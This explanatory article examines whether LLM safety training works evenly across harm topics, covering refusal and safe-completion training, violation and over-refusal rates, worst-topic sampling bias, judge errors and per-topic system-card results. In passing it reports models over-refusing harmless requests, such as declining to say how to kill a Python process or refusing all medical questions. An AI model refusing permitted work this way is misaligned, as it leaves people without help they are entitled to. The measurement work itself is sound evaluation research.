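# Does safety training generalize evenly across topics and domains?

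## How models are trained to refuse, and what an uneven result would look like

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Afterwards it can usually explain how a vaccine works, and it may also be able to explain how to defraud a pensioner. Safety training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

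Developers and researchers sort requests into topics, meaning subject areas or harm categories such as self-harm, fraud or biology. Safety training need not work equally well in all of them. Picture an invented model, M. It refuses requests for help with weapons almost every time. Yet a user who asks whether to stop taking a prescribed heart drug gets a confident yes, and a user who asks where to put a retirement fund gets the name of a single stock. Nobody has tricked M. These are plain requests: the users state them directly and make no attempt to disguise them or get round the safety training. (A prompt crafted to get round it is a jailbreak.)

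### From a written policy to a trained model

Training starts from a written policy. One public example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a long document on how the company wants its models to behave. Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can switch off a root-level rule, while a developer-level rule is a default that a business building on the model may override. The ban on helping with illicit acts is root-level. The rule on medical, legal and financial questions, which is to inform the user but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional, is developer-level. So even in the written policy, M's strong topic and its weak ones would not have the same protection. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions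 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged.

In the second step, the developer turns the policy into example responses and trains the model to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People used to write or label most of the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to automate the work for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI takes a prompt already labeled with a safety category, adds the policy text for that category, and has a model reason about the policy and respond. A second model, also given the policy text, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then removes the policy text from the prompt before training, so that the new model has to recall the policy without seeing it.

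Next, the developer needs a way to score responses that nobody wrote in advance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. A language model can make the comparisons instead, as in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques responses against written principles. OpenAI points out that both methods use the written standard only to produce labels, so the model being trained has to infer the rule from many labelled examples. OpenAI's reward model for deliberative alignment receives the policy text when it scores responses.

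Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

### From flat refusal to safe completion

For years, developers mostly rewarded models for either complying fully or refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show a weakness of this approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. One read like an engineering exercise and the other sounded more like a plan. The model answered the first in full and refused the second outright. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, with little regard for the information its answer would contain.

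Safe completion moves the judgement to the output. During fine-tuning the model learns to pick one of three responses: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general where detail would be dangerous, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer. In reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues score each response from 0 to 1 for safety and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and multiply:

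reward = helpfulness × safety

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, an answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. In an invented example, a fully helpful but plainly dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a careful partial answer scores 0.7 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so the careful answer gets by far the highest reward. If the developer added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get 1.0 and the curt refusal 1.1, nearly a tie.

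To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, and ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal model on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe responses were also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale. A model applying OpenAI's own policy assigned these grades, which is a reason for some caution. But human reviewers who never saw the policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal model, and more often found its responses more helpful. OpenAI built the method into GPT-5. A later paper, *ALTSTEER* (2026), goes in a similar direction, with a technique that keeps the refusal but shapes the rest of the response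 toward explanation and constructive alternatives.

Counting refusals is therefore no longer a good way to measure safety, because a response can open with an apology and still include the dangerous information, or answer at length and stay safe. A judge, which can be a person but is much more often another model, has to read the content and decide whether it is safe.

### Where topics enter

Topics come into this process at three points, and unevenness can enter at any of them.

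Unevenness can first enter through the policy. In the safe-completion work, every prompt belongs to a safety category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy. Each category has its own written specification of what counts as unsafe, so a harm that fits no category has no specification.

Companies rarely publish how many training examples they use for each topic, but Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a similar open training set and documented it in *STAR-1*. They gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They sorted these into eight categories, wrote a policy for each, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produce the responses. A judge model gave full marks to only 2,368. They cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from the largest categories and sources, so that no type of harm would dominate. An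 even split would leave 125 examples per category. Fine-tuning on these 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, improved the safety scores of five models by 40% on average.

The eight categories are hate and harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. They don't include medical or financial advice. Some bad medical advice would probably count as misinformation, but a developer could balance these eight categories perfectly and still end up with something like M.

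Third, the judge's rules matter because the judge both filters the training data and grades the finished model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, gives results by category, with model graders checking each response against the relevant policy. On a set of difficult conversations, the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on violent and nonviolent illicit requests, an improvement OpenAI credits to safe completion. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, and a single average over all the categories would have hidden these losses. OpenAI's reviewers found the failures on exploitative sexual content to be of low severity.

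### Putting numbers on it

The two main measures are the violation rate and the over-refusal rate. The violation rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that break the safety policy being tested. A request counts as harmful if the obvious full answer would break that policy, so a frightened patient's question can qualify as well as a bomb-maker's. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

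A model can do badly on either false refusals or unsafe answers without doing badly on the other. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured close equivalents of both rates in 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). On one benchmark of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful ones. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the figures were 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata, a small model from India, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Many of the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the levels are weak evidence about current systems. Measuring both rates still matters, because a model that refuses every medical question has a perfect violation rate on medicine but is useless to patients.

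A topic gap is the difference in either rate between two topics for the same model. The worst-topic rate is the highest violation rate among the topics tested. Here are some figures for M, all invented:

| Topic | M's violation rate | Harmful requests in the test | Harmful requests in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1% | 800 | 200 |
| Medical advice | 30% | 100 | 500 |
| Financial advice | 20% | 100 | 300 |
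| All topics | | 5.8% violations | 21.2% violations |

The gap between medical advice and weapons is 29 percentage points, and the rate on the worst topic is 30%. The test's overall rate is 5.8% because four-fifths of its requests are about weapons.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

The last two columns of the table show a distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The term covers two situations that require different responses.

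In the table, only the mix of known topics has changed. M behaves on each topic exactly as it did before, and the overall rate is still a weighted average:

overall violation rate = sum over topics of (share of requests × violation rate on that topic)

If the rate for each topic is known, the overall rate can be recalculated for a new mix of topics. Al Hasan and Biswas make a related correction when they compare how often models refuse prompts about different demographic groups. Some groups appear more often in a benchmark's toxic prompts, which raises their refusal rates regardless of how the model treats them. Holding the share of toxic prompts fixed changed some refusal rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for the European model Teuken. A developer who expects the mix to change can also train for the worst case, such as with group distributionally robust optimization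 (group DRO), which minimizes the loss for the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss.

In the other situation, users ask M about a topic that safety training never covered, such as legal advice. The formula now includes an unknown rate for legal questions, which can't be calculated by reweighting the rates for weapons, medicine and finance. M might handle legal questions as well as it handles weapons, or worse than it handles medicine, depending on what it learned in training. If it learned some general notion of harm, its caution may extend to law. If it only learned to react to talk of explosives, it will have legal knowledge without the caution to go with it, a failure known as mismatched generalization.

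In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI lists reasons why its released models still depart from its written policy. Two are that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### Four explanations for the same gap

Suppose a benchmark reports a 29-point gap between M's results on medical advice and on weapons. At least four things could have caused it, alone or together: less training data, harder requests, a looser policy or a different judging standard in one of the domains. Each needs a different fix, so later evidence has to show which ones are responsible.

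M may have had less training data on medicine than on weapons, perhaps a few dozen examples compared with thousands. This is the easiest of the four explanations for the developer to test, because the developer can add medical examples, change nothing else and measure again.

Or the medical requests may be harder to judge. The intent behind many weapons requests is fairly clear from the wording, but a nurse, a worried parent and someone in danger might all ask about drug doses in the same words. A topic made up mostly of such questions would probably look worse than weapons even after equal training. Yuan and colleagues partly address this by sorting prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and comparing categories within each group, although they concede that intent is fairly subjective.

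The third possibility is that M is doing what its developer asked. A looser policy on medicine would lead M to answer more medical questions. OpenAI, for example, counts it as an error if a model responds to a question about buying a stock only by saying that it is not a licensed adviser; the model should help the user think through the decision. A tester who applies the developer's own policy would find a smaller gap between topics, or none, because permitted answers are not violations. An outside benchmark with stricter rules would count the same answers against M.

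Finally, the judge may apply different standards to the two topics. In one *Model Spec* example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. Telling the user flatly that they have orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure, is a violation because it is a diagnosis, but naming the condition as a typical cause and advising when to see a doctor is fine. A judge without that rule could easily pass both answers. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two models from different families grade the same responses, the two gave very similar over-refusal rates but substantially different harmful compliance rates. If rescoring M's stored responses with a second judge lowered the medical rate from 30% to 15% and left the weapons rate at 1%, about half of the gap would depend on the choice of judge.

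## Measuring safety topic by topic

A tester should check that a 29-point gap is real before looking for its cause. Small samples, an unreliable judge or badly matched prompts can each produce a gap between two topics that the model handles equally well, or hide a real one.

### Four summaries of the same results

Write v_t for the model's violation rate on topic t, and w_t for that topic's share of the harmful requests. Testers have four common ways to summarize the results:

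| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | sum over topics of w_t × v_t | How often does the model break the policy on this mix of requests? |
| Worst-topic rate | max v_t | How often does it break the policy for someone who asks only about its weakest topic? |
| Topic gap | v_a − v_b | How many more violations per 100 harmful requests are there on topic a than on topic b? |
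| Ratio of rates | v_a ÷ v_b | How many times as likely is a violation on topic a? |

With more than two topics, testers usually compute the gap and the ratio from the highest and lowest rates. The same formulas work for over-refusal if testers use harmless requests instead of harmful ones.

An average violation rate can hide a weak topic. Suppose 10% of the requests in a test are about one topic, and a model breaks the policy on 15.5% of those requests and 0.5% of the rest. Its average is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15.5% = 2%, the same as for a model with a 2% rate on every topic. But someone who asks only about the weak topic will get violations at nearly eight times the average rate. The average can even improve while the weak topic gets worse. If the rate falls to 0.1% on the other topics and rises to 18% on the weak one, the average drops to 1.89%.

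The gap and the ratio can also give very different impressions. When Al Hasan and Biswas broke down results on hateful prompts by target group, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.20% of prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims. The ratio is 5, but the gap is only 0.16 percentage points, or fewer than two extra unsafe answers per thousand prompts. A model with rates of 40% and 20% would have a ratio of only 2, but 200 extra unsafe answers per thousand. It is best to report both measures, along with the rates themselves. The ratio is also very unstable when the lower rate is close to zero, and undefined when it is zero.

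### Why the worst topic usually looks worse than it is

When a tester singles out the topic with the highest observed violation rate, part of that rate is usually due to bad luck. If a test has ten topics with 50 prompts each, and a model's true violation rate is 5% on every topic, most topics will have between one and four violations, but often at least one will have none, and often at least one will have five or more. On average, the highest observed rate will be about 10% and the lowest about 1%, so the tester would report a gap of nine percentage points even though the true rates are equal. In about 55% of such tests, at least one topic would have no violations, so the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest would be undefined.

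These sample sizes are realistic. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) combines several benchmarks, including one with 700 prompts in 14 categories, an average of 50 per category. Another, SORRY-Bench, has 440 prompts in 44 categories. If the true rate were 5% on every topic, the worst of 44 topics with ten prompts each would show a rate of about 24% on average. With ten topics and 500 prompts on each, the worst would show about 6.5%.

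Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every measure of differences between groups that they examined. For the variance, the size of the bias has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average squared standard error

In the ten-topic example the true variance is zero, but sampling error alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of about 3 points. The tester can estimate the variance due to sampling error and subtract it. Bootstrapping, a common shortcut, resamples the test data many times and recalculates the measure each time. This does not solve the problem, because the resulting interval is centred on a number that is already too high and the resampling adds more noise. On a standard dataset about income, Lum and colleagues found statistically significant differences between groups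 with the uncorrected measures, but not after applying their correction.

Topics with few prompts are especially likely to rank at the top or bottom. The same happens with schools. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a finding that six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3% in the state, about four times as many as expected from their share of all schools. A few strong pupils can move a small school's average a long way, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that small schools are better.

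### Intervals, fresh prompts and partial pooling

A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample estimates the violation rate. For five violations in 50 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from about 4% to 21%. For no violations in 50 prompts, it still reaches 7%, so a perfect score is weak evidence of a very low rate. The tester also has to allow for the number of topics, because with ten independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true rate is about 40%. Using a 99.5% interval for each topic reduces that chance to about 5%.

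Some differences are large enough to survive this. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had trained annotators label 1,250 prompts and responses from two OpenAI models for severity in four harm categories. When a prompt contained harmful sexual content, the response did too in 24.9% of cases, with an interval from 19.3% to 31.5%. For hate, violence and self-harm, the figures were between 7.3% and 11.3%. The difference remained after an adjustment for making several comparisons. (These rates count even mild harmful content, so they are not quite violation rates.)

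The simplest way to fix the selection problem is to retest with new prompts. The tester finds the worst topic with one set of prompts, writes or samples a new set for that topic in the same way, and reports the rate on the new set. In the example with a true rate of 5% everywhere, the second result would average 5%, because luck in the first round has no effect on the second. Retesting the worst three or four topics makes sense, since the topic with the worst first result may not actually be the worst.

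Sometimes there is no money for more prompts. *SureMap* (2024) describes two extremes for this situation. A tester can use each group's own rate, which is noisy, or give every group the overall average, which is biased unless the groups are all alike but can still be closer to the truth when samples are small. Partial pooling is a compromise. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, build on a formula that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. In its simplest form:

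pooled estimate = γ × (topic's own rate) + (1 − γ) × (average across topics)

γ = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the true rates between topics, which the tester estimates from all the data, and d is the sampling variance of this topic's measured rate. Suppose the average is 5%, one topic shows 10% on 50 prompts, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. Then γ is about 0.49 and the estimate is 7.4%. With 500 prompts, γ would be about 0.90 and the estimate 9.5%, because the topic's own result would be much more reliable.

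Kawano and colleagues also pool along a taxonomy, so that the data borrowed for a small topic comes mainly from related topics. They tested their methods on two datasets where they knew every outcome. The pooled estimates were more accurate than separate ones, and their 95% intervals covered the truth about 95% of the time. For safety work, the drawback is that pooling pulls the estimate for an exceptionally dangerous topic toward the average if the topic has few prompts, which makes it harder for testers to find the topics they are looking for. I would treat a high raw rate on a small topic as a reason to write more prompts, even when the pooled estimate looks fine.

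### How judge errors distort a gap

So far the examples have treated the judge as always right. Let s be the share of true violations that the judge catches, its sensitivity, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If the true violation rate is v, the judge will on average report:

reported rate = s × v + f × (1 − v)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this relationship to the share of correct answers, but it works equally well for violations. If a judge catches 85% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, a topic with a true violation rate of 2% gets a reported rate of 0.85 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.6%. A topic with a true rate of 10% gets 13%. The gap between the topics shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6.4, and the ratio falls from 5 to about 2. On the safer topic, about three-quarters of the flagged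 responses are false alarms.

If the tester knows s and f, the correction is easy:

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the second topic, that gives (13% − 5%) ÷ 0.80 = 10%. Low rates tend to need the most correction. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2% when deciding whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. With those error rates, the correction lowers a reported 5% to 2.1% but leaves a reported 20% at 20%.

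The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both topics. Suppose instead that on weapons it catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, while on finance it catches 60% and wrongly flags 10%. If the true violation rate were 5% on both topics, the measured rates would be 5.7% for weapons and 12.5% for finance, a gap due entirely to the judge's errors.

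LLM judges seem less dependable on advice than on violence. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge responses to both kinds of request and then translations of those responses. Their safety verdicts were generally more consistent on violence and other overt harms than on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge, Command-A, gave matching verdicts on 98.7% of the advice comparisons, but it gave nearly every response the same verdict, and its agreement was barely better than chance. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice responses unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. The researchers had no correct labels for comparison, so they measured consistency rather than accuracy.

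Which topic looks worst can depend on the judge. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) ran three specialized safety judges on the same responses from five small open models. Each judge flagged between 14% and 20% of responses overall, but on fraud, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8%, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. Of the 20 topics, cyberattacks had the second-highest rate according to LlamaGuard and the third-lowest according to ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma probably flagged so little fraud because it checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and fraud fits none of these well.

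Hu and colleagues compared model graders with human labels and found that the graders did poorly. Annotators considered fewer than a quarter of the responses flagged by a GPT-5 grader harmful, and the grader caught fewer than half of the responses they did consider harmful. Among the 329 response-grading errors that Hu and colleagues analysed, violence accounted for the most false alarms and sexual content for the most misses. Both kinds of error would make the gap between sexual content and violence look smaller than it is. False-alarm rates also vary widely between models, ranging from 3% to 90% among the 20 judges in *AICompanionBench* (2026), which covers conversations with AI companions.

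A tester therefore has to check the judge against human labels within each topic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened this apparent gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A shared correction can distort a comparison of one model across two topics in the same way, and Mistral Large was also much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers than its mathematics answers.

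These checks require many human labels. In one case from Lee and colleagues, getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 human-labelled examples, even with unlimited test prompts. At that rate, ten topics would need about 2,000 labels. The sample must also include enough true violations to estimate sensitivity, which is difficult on topics where violations are rare.

### Making the prompts comparable

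Even with a perfect judge, two topics can have different rates of harmful responses because one got harder prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page shows how six older models responded to a benchmark of 939 requests they were supposed to refuse. These include requests to tell a dirty joke, help someone avoid a drunk-driving conviction, and identify someone's niece by her voice. The models' rates of harmful responses ranged from 0.3% to 9.1%, but a comparison between topics would depend heavily on which topics included requests like the one for a joke.

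How the prompts were collected matters just as much. If a tester takes weapons prompts from a random sample of conversations and medical prompts from user complaints, the medical failure rate will be higher even for a model that handles both topics equally well. Collecting more prompts the same way doesn't remove this bias. Kawano and colleagues simulated it using real conversations that users had rated, sampling rejected responses at about twice the rate of others. The estimates stayed biased as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

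A fairer test starts by matching difficulty. Annotators can grade every prompt for severity, as Hu and colleagues did on a four-point scale, and for how clearly it reveals the user's intent. The tester then compares topics within each level, or gives every topic the same mix of levels:

adjusted rate for a topic = sum over levels of (common share of level × topic's violation rate at that level)

Here is an invented case in which the model treats the two topics identically:

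| | Weapons | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts with clear intent | 80% | 20% |
| Violation rate when intent is clear | 4% | 4% |
| Violation rate when intent is ambiguous | 20% | 20% |
| Unadjusted violation rate | 7.2% | 16.8% |
| Adjusted rate, with half of each kind | 12% | 12% |

The unadjusted gap of 9.6 points comes entirely from the mix of prompts, but it may still matter. If real medical requests are mostly ambiguous, users will get more violations on medicine, whatever the adjusted rates are. The unadjusted rate on a representative sample measures the harm in use, while the adjusted rate better shows whether safety training works less well on the topic. Matching also depends on how well the prompts are graded, and it is hard to judge when a hateful prompt and a question about drug doses are equally severe.

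The second step is to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject in similar words, such as how to forge an invoice and how to spot a forged one. XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, works roughly like this. Llama-2 refused to answer one of its safe prompts, about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Such pairs show whether a model keeps its violation rate low by avoiding the whole topic.

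Finally, the tester should use one judge with one written policy for all topics, and check the judge separately on each topic. Using a different judge for each topic would mix differences between judges into the measured gap between topics.

### How the categories change the answer

The worst-topic rate also depends on how the tester divides the topics. Suppose a model has a 4% violation rate on 100 fraud prompts, with a rate of 16% on the 20 about defrauding elderly people and 1% on the other 80. The highest rate within fraud is then 4% if the tester treats fraud as one topic, but 16% if the tester splits it into these two groups. A broad category's rate is an average of the rates inside it, so splitting categories can raise the true worst-topic rate but never lower it. In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, the Airavata model gave unsafe answers to 4.22% of hateful prompts overall, but to 8.99%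 of those about people with mental disabilities.

Splitting also leaves fewer prompts in each category, which further exaggerates the worst topic's observed rate. Two tests with different numbers of categories can therefore produce different worst-topic rates for the same model, both because finer categories can reveal real differences and because smaller samples are noisier. Coverage is extremely uneven in RAG-Safety-Bench, whose full version has 304 questions about explosives and eight about biological weapons, because the researchers drew the questions from Wikipedia and found far more usable material on explosives. They cut most topics to about 20 questions for their analysis, but biological weapons had only five, so a single response changes a model's rate on that topic by 20 percentage points.

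A worst-topic score reflects only the topics the tester includes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser exclude specialized advice, including medical and legal advice, because it is often poorly defined and depends heavily on context. That is reasonable, but it would remove both of the weak topics of model M from the first section and make the model look very safe. The best protection against this is to fix the categories before seeing any results and to report both broad and narrow ones.

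### When a model is too weak to answer

A model can avoid giving dangerous information because it refuses or because it doesn't know any. A violation rate combines the two:

violation rate = share of harmful requests it can answer × share of those it does answer

Suppose a model can answer 20% of the harmful requests about radiological weapons and complies with half of those. It can answer all the harmful requests about fraud and complies with 10%. The violation rate is 10% on both topics, but refusal is much weaker on radiological weapons. If a later version can answer every request and its safety training works no better, the violation rate on radiological weapons would rise to 50%.

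Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated these two causes by giving models the missing knowledge. They asked each harmful question with no documents, with a set of Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with related articles that did not, and with random articles. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer to 6.4% of the questions with no documents and 41.3% with the articles that included the answer. For Ministral-3-8B, the rates were 26.0% and 90.7%. Harmful responses tended to increase most on topics such as radiological weapons, explosives, drugs and chemical weapons, which suggests that some of the models' apparent safety on technical topics came from not knowing the answers.

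The documents may also have weakened the models' refusals directly. Qwen-2.5-7B gave more harmful responses with related articles than with none, even though those articles didn't contain the answer. The other models' rates with related articles were mostly close to or below their usual rates, so ignorance probably explains a good part of the increase, but the experiment doesn't show how much. The random articles had the opposite effect. Phi-4 refused one question on ethical grounds when it had no documents, but with articles about gardening it said only that it couldn't find the information. A judge would count both responses as safe, though only the first is evidence of safety training.

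Low capability can also make a model look dangerous. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice questions, and some then answered safety prompts with a single letter. LlamaGuard flagged many of these responses as unsafe. For one version of Qwen-3-4B, the measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27% to 49%, even though a one-letter answer doesn't help an attacker. Before comparing topics, a tester should therefore ask the model harmless questions that need the same knowledge and read a sample of its responses to check that they make sense.

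## How often models give harmful answers to ordinary requests, by topic

Most of the current evidence on topic gaps comes from system cards. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an August update to the models behind ChatGPT, has one of the fullest tables. OpenAI ran six model versions on difficult conversations based on real use, at the lowest reasoning effort and without the separate filters that normally catch bad outputs. It scored each topic by the share of responses that did not break its policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, scored 0.997 on nonviolent illicit behavior, 0.906 on extremism and 0.765 on gore.

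Subtracting each score from 1 gives the violation rate. In percent, the results are:

| Topic | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 (May) | GPT-5.5 (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 9.9 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 6.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Extremism | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
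| Hate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Self-harm | 15.4 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Gore | 18.8 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 17.3 | 23.5 | 13.5 |
| Sexual content | 11.2 | 16.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.8 | 17.1 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Unweighted average | 10.1 | 13.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

Sol's worst-topic rate is 23.5%, and the gap between gore and nonviolent illicit behavior is about 23 percentage points.

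### Topics that move separately

OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and prompts change over time. It provides the table's scores for comparing models, so each row shows how the score for one topic changed from version to version.

Harmful answers about nonviolent illicit behavior became less common with almost every release, and Sol's rate is about a twentieth of GPT-5.3's. Results on gore got much worse in the first version of GPT-5.5, recovered over the next two updates, and got worse again in Sol. On sexual content, the May update cut the rate from 16.4% to 1.1%, but by August Sol had lost about half of that improvement. OpenAI found that Sol differed significantly from the June model only on gore and sexual content. Luna, a smaller model released the same day as Sol, differed significantly from the June model only on gore,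 where it did better.

The average rate of harmful answers was 5.8% in both May and June, but the rates for individual topics changed. The rate on self-harm halved, and the rate on sexual content involving minors rose from 0.9% to 6.1%.

The rates for some related topics do move together. Those for the two kinds of sexual content changed in the same direction at every step in the table. What a model learns about one may carry over to the other, or OpenAI may change the training data for both at the same time, and the table is consistent with either explanation.

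Several of the smaller changes are probably noise. The six extremism scores take only three values, 0.906, 0.925 and 0.943, which match five, four and three failures in 53 prompts. If the test is that small, the 95% interval for Sol's failure rate runs from about 4% to 20%, and the apparent rise since June is two extra failures. The hate scores similarly match a set of 57 prompts, with at most two failures for any model.

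On a separate test that combines text and images, Sol's violation rate on extremism was 5.0% and Luna's was 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for the June model. OpenAI considers Sol's change insignificant and gives little statistical weight to Luna's. But Sol's results on extremism have now worsened in two tests with different prompts, which is weak evidence of a real decline, though stronger than either result alone. A tester could settle the question with little effort by writing a few hundred new extremism prompts.

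### Why the rows are not comparable with each other

The table doesn't show that OpenAI's safety training works far better on fraud than on gore, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose a model fails on one in 20 gore requests and one in 2,000 fraud requests. A tester who collects the failures and similar cases on each topic could end up with two sets of prompts that are equally hard for the model, which would hide the hundredfold difference in ordinary use. Selecting prompts this way could also create a gap where none exists, if the failures on one topic were easier to fix than those on the other.

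Changes within a row are better evidence about training. Gore's violation rate fell from 39.6% to 20.3% between the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant and its May update. Both versions were tested on the same prompts, with the same policy and judge, so none of these can explain the drop, unless the judge happened to grade the new model's style of response differently. The model changed in a way that affected gore far more than, say, extremism. OpenAI may have added training examples about gore or changed what those examples taught the model to do, but an outsider can't tell which without seeing the training data.

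The gore results also probably don't come from an inability to recognize graphic violence. OpenAI has a stricter policy for users under 18, and on the test of that policy, Sol's violation rate on gore was 12.8%, about half its rate on the adult test. Its rates on sexual content and self-harm were lower too. The two tests use different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the model can evidently apply a stricter standard. The adult result may partly reflect uncertainty about how graphic a response to an adult is allowed to be.

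### Forecasts from real conversations

For a sense of how often violations happen in practice, a tester needs ordinary conversations and not a collection of hard ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the original July release, includes a forecast of this kind. OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation, and it works as follows:

1. OpenAI samples past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It leaves out conversations with images or audio.
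2. It removes the last response from each conversation and has GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. An automated grader labels the new responses for each kind of disallowed content.
4. OpenAI does the same with GPT-5.5 and compares the two simulated rates, so that any flaw common to both simulations largely cancels out.

OpenAI forecast very low violation rates: about 0.0086% of conversation turns for harassment, 0.07% for sexual content (up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5) and 0.02% for mental health (down from 0.03%). On the hard prompts in August, a later version of Sol had a violation rate of 8.6% on sexual content, more than a hundred times the forecast.

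Most of that difference comes from what each number counts. The benchmark rate is a share of responses to difficult requests, while the forecast is a share of all turns, including the ones about recipes and spreadsheets:

forecast rate = share of turns with a harmful request on the topic × violation rate on those requests

If 1% of all turns contain a sexual request that the model should handle with care, a forecast of 0.07% means a violation rate of 7%. If the share is 10%, the violation rate is 0.7%. The forecast rate for harassment is about an eighth of that for sexual content, but the model could easily be worse at handling harassment if users ask for it much less often. The forecast is therefore a good measure of how much harm each topic contributes in use, but not of how well the model learned each topic. Measuring that would also require knowing how many harmful requests each topic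 receives, which developers seldom publish.

OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on conversations with GPT-5.5 for which OpenAI already knew the real rates. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would usually appear as about 8 or 12. Errors were larger for rare categories, mostly in line with what chance would produce.

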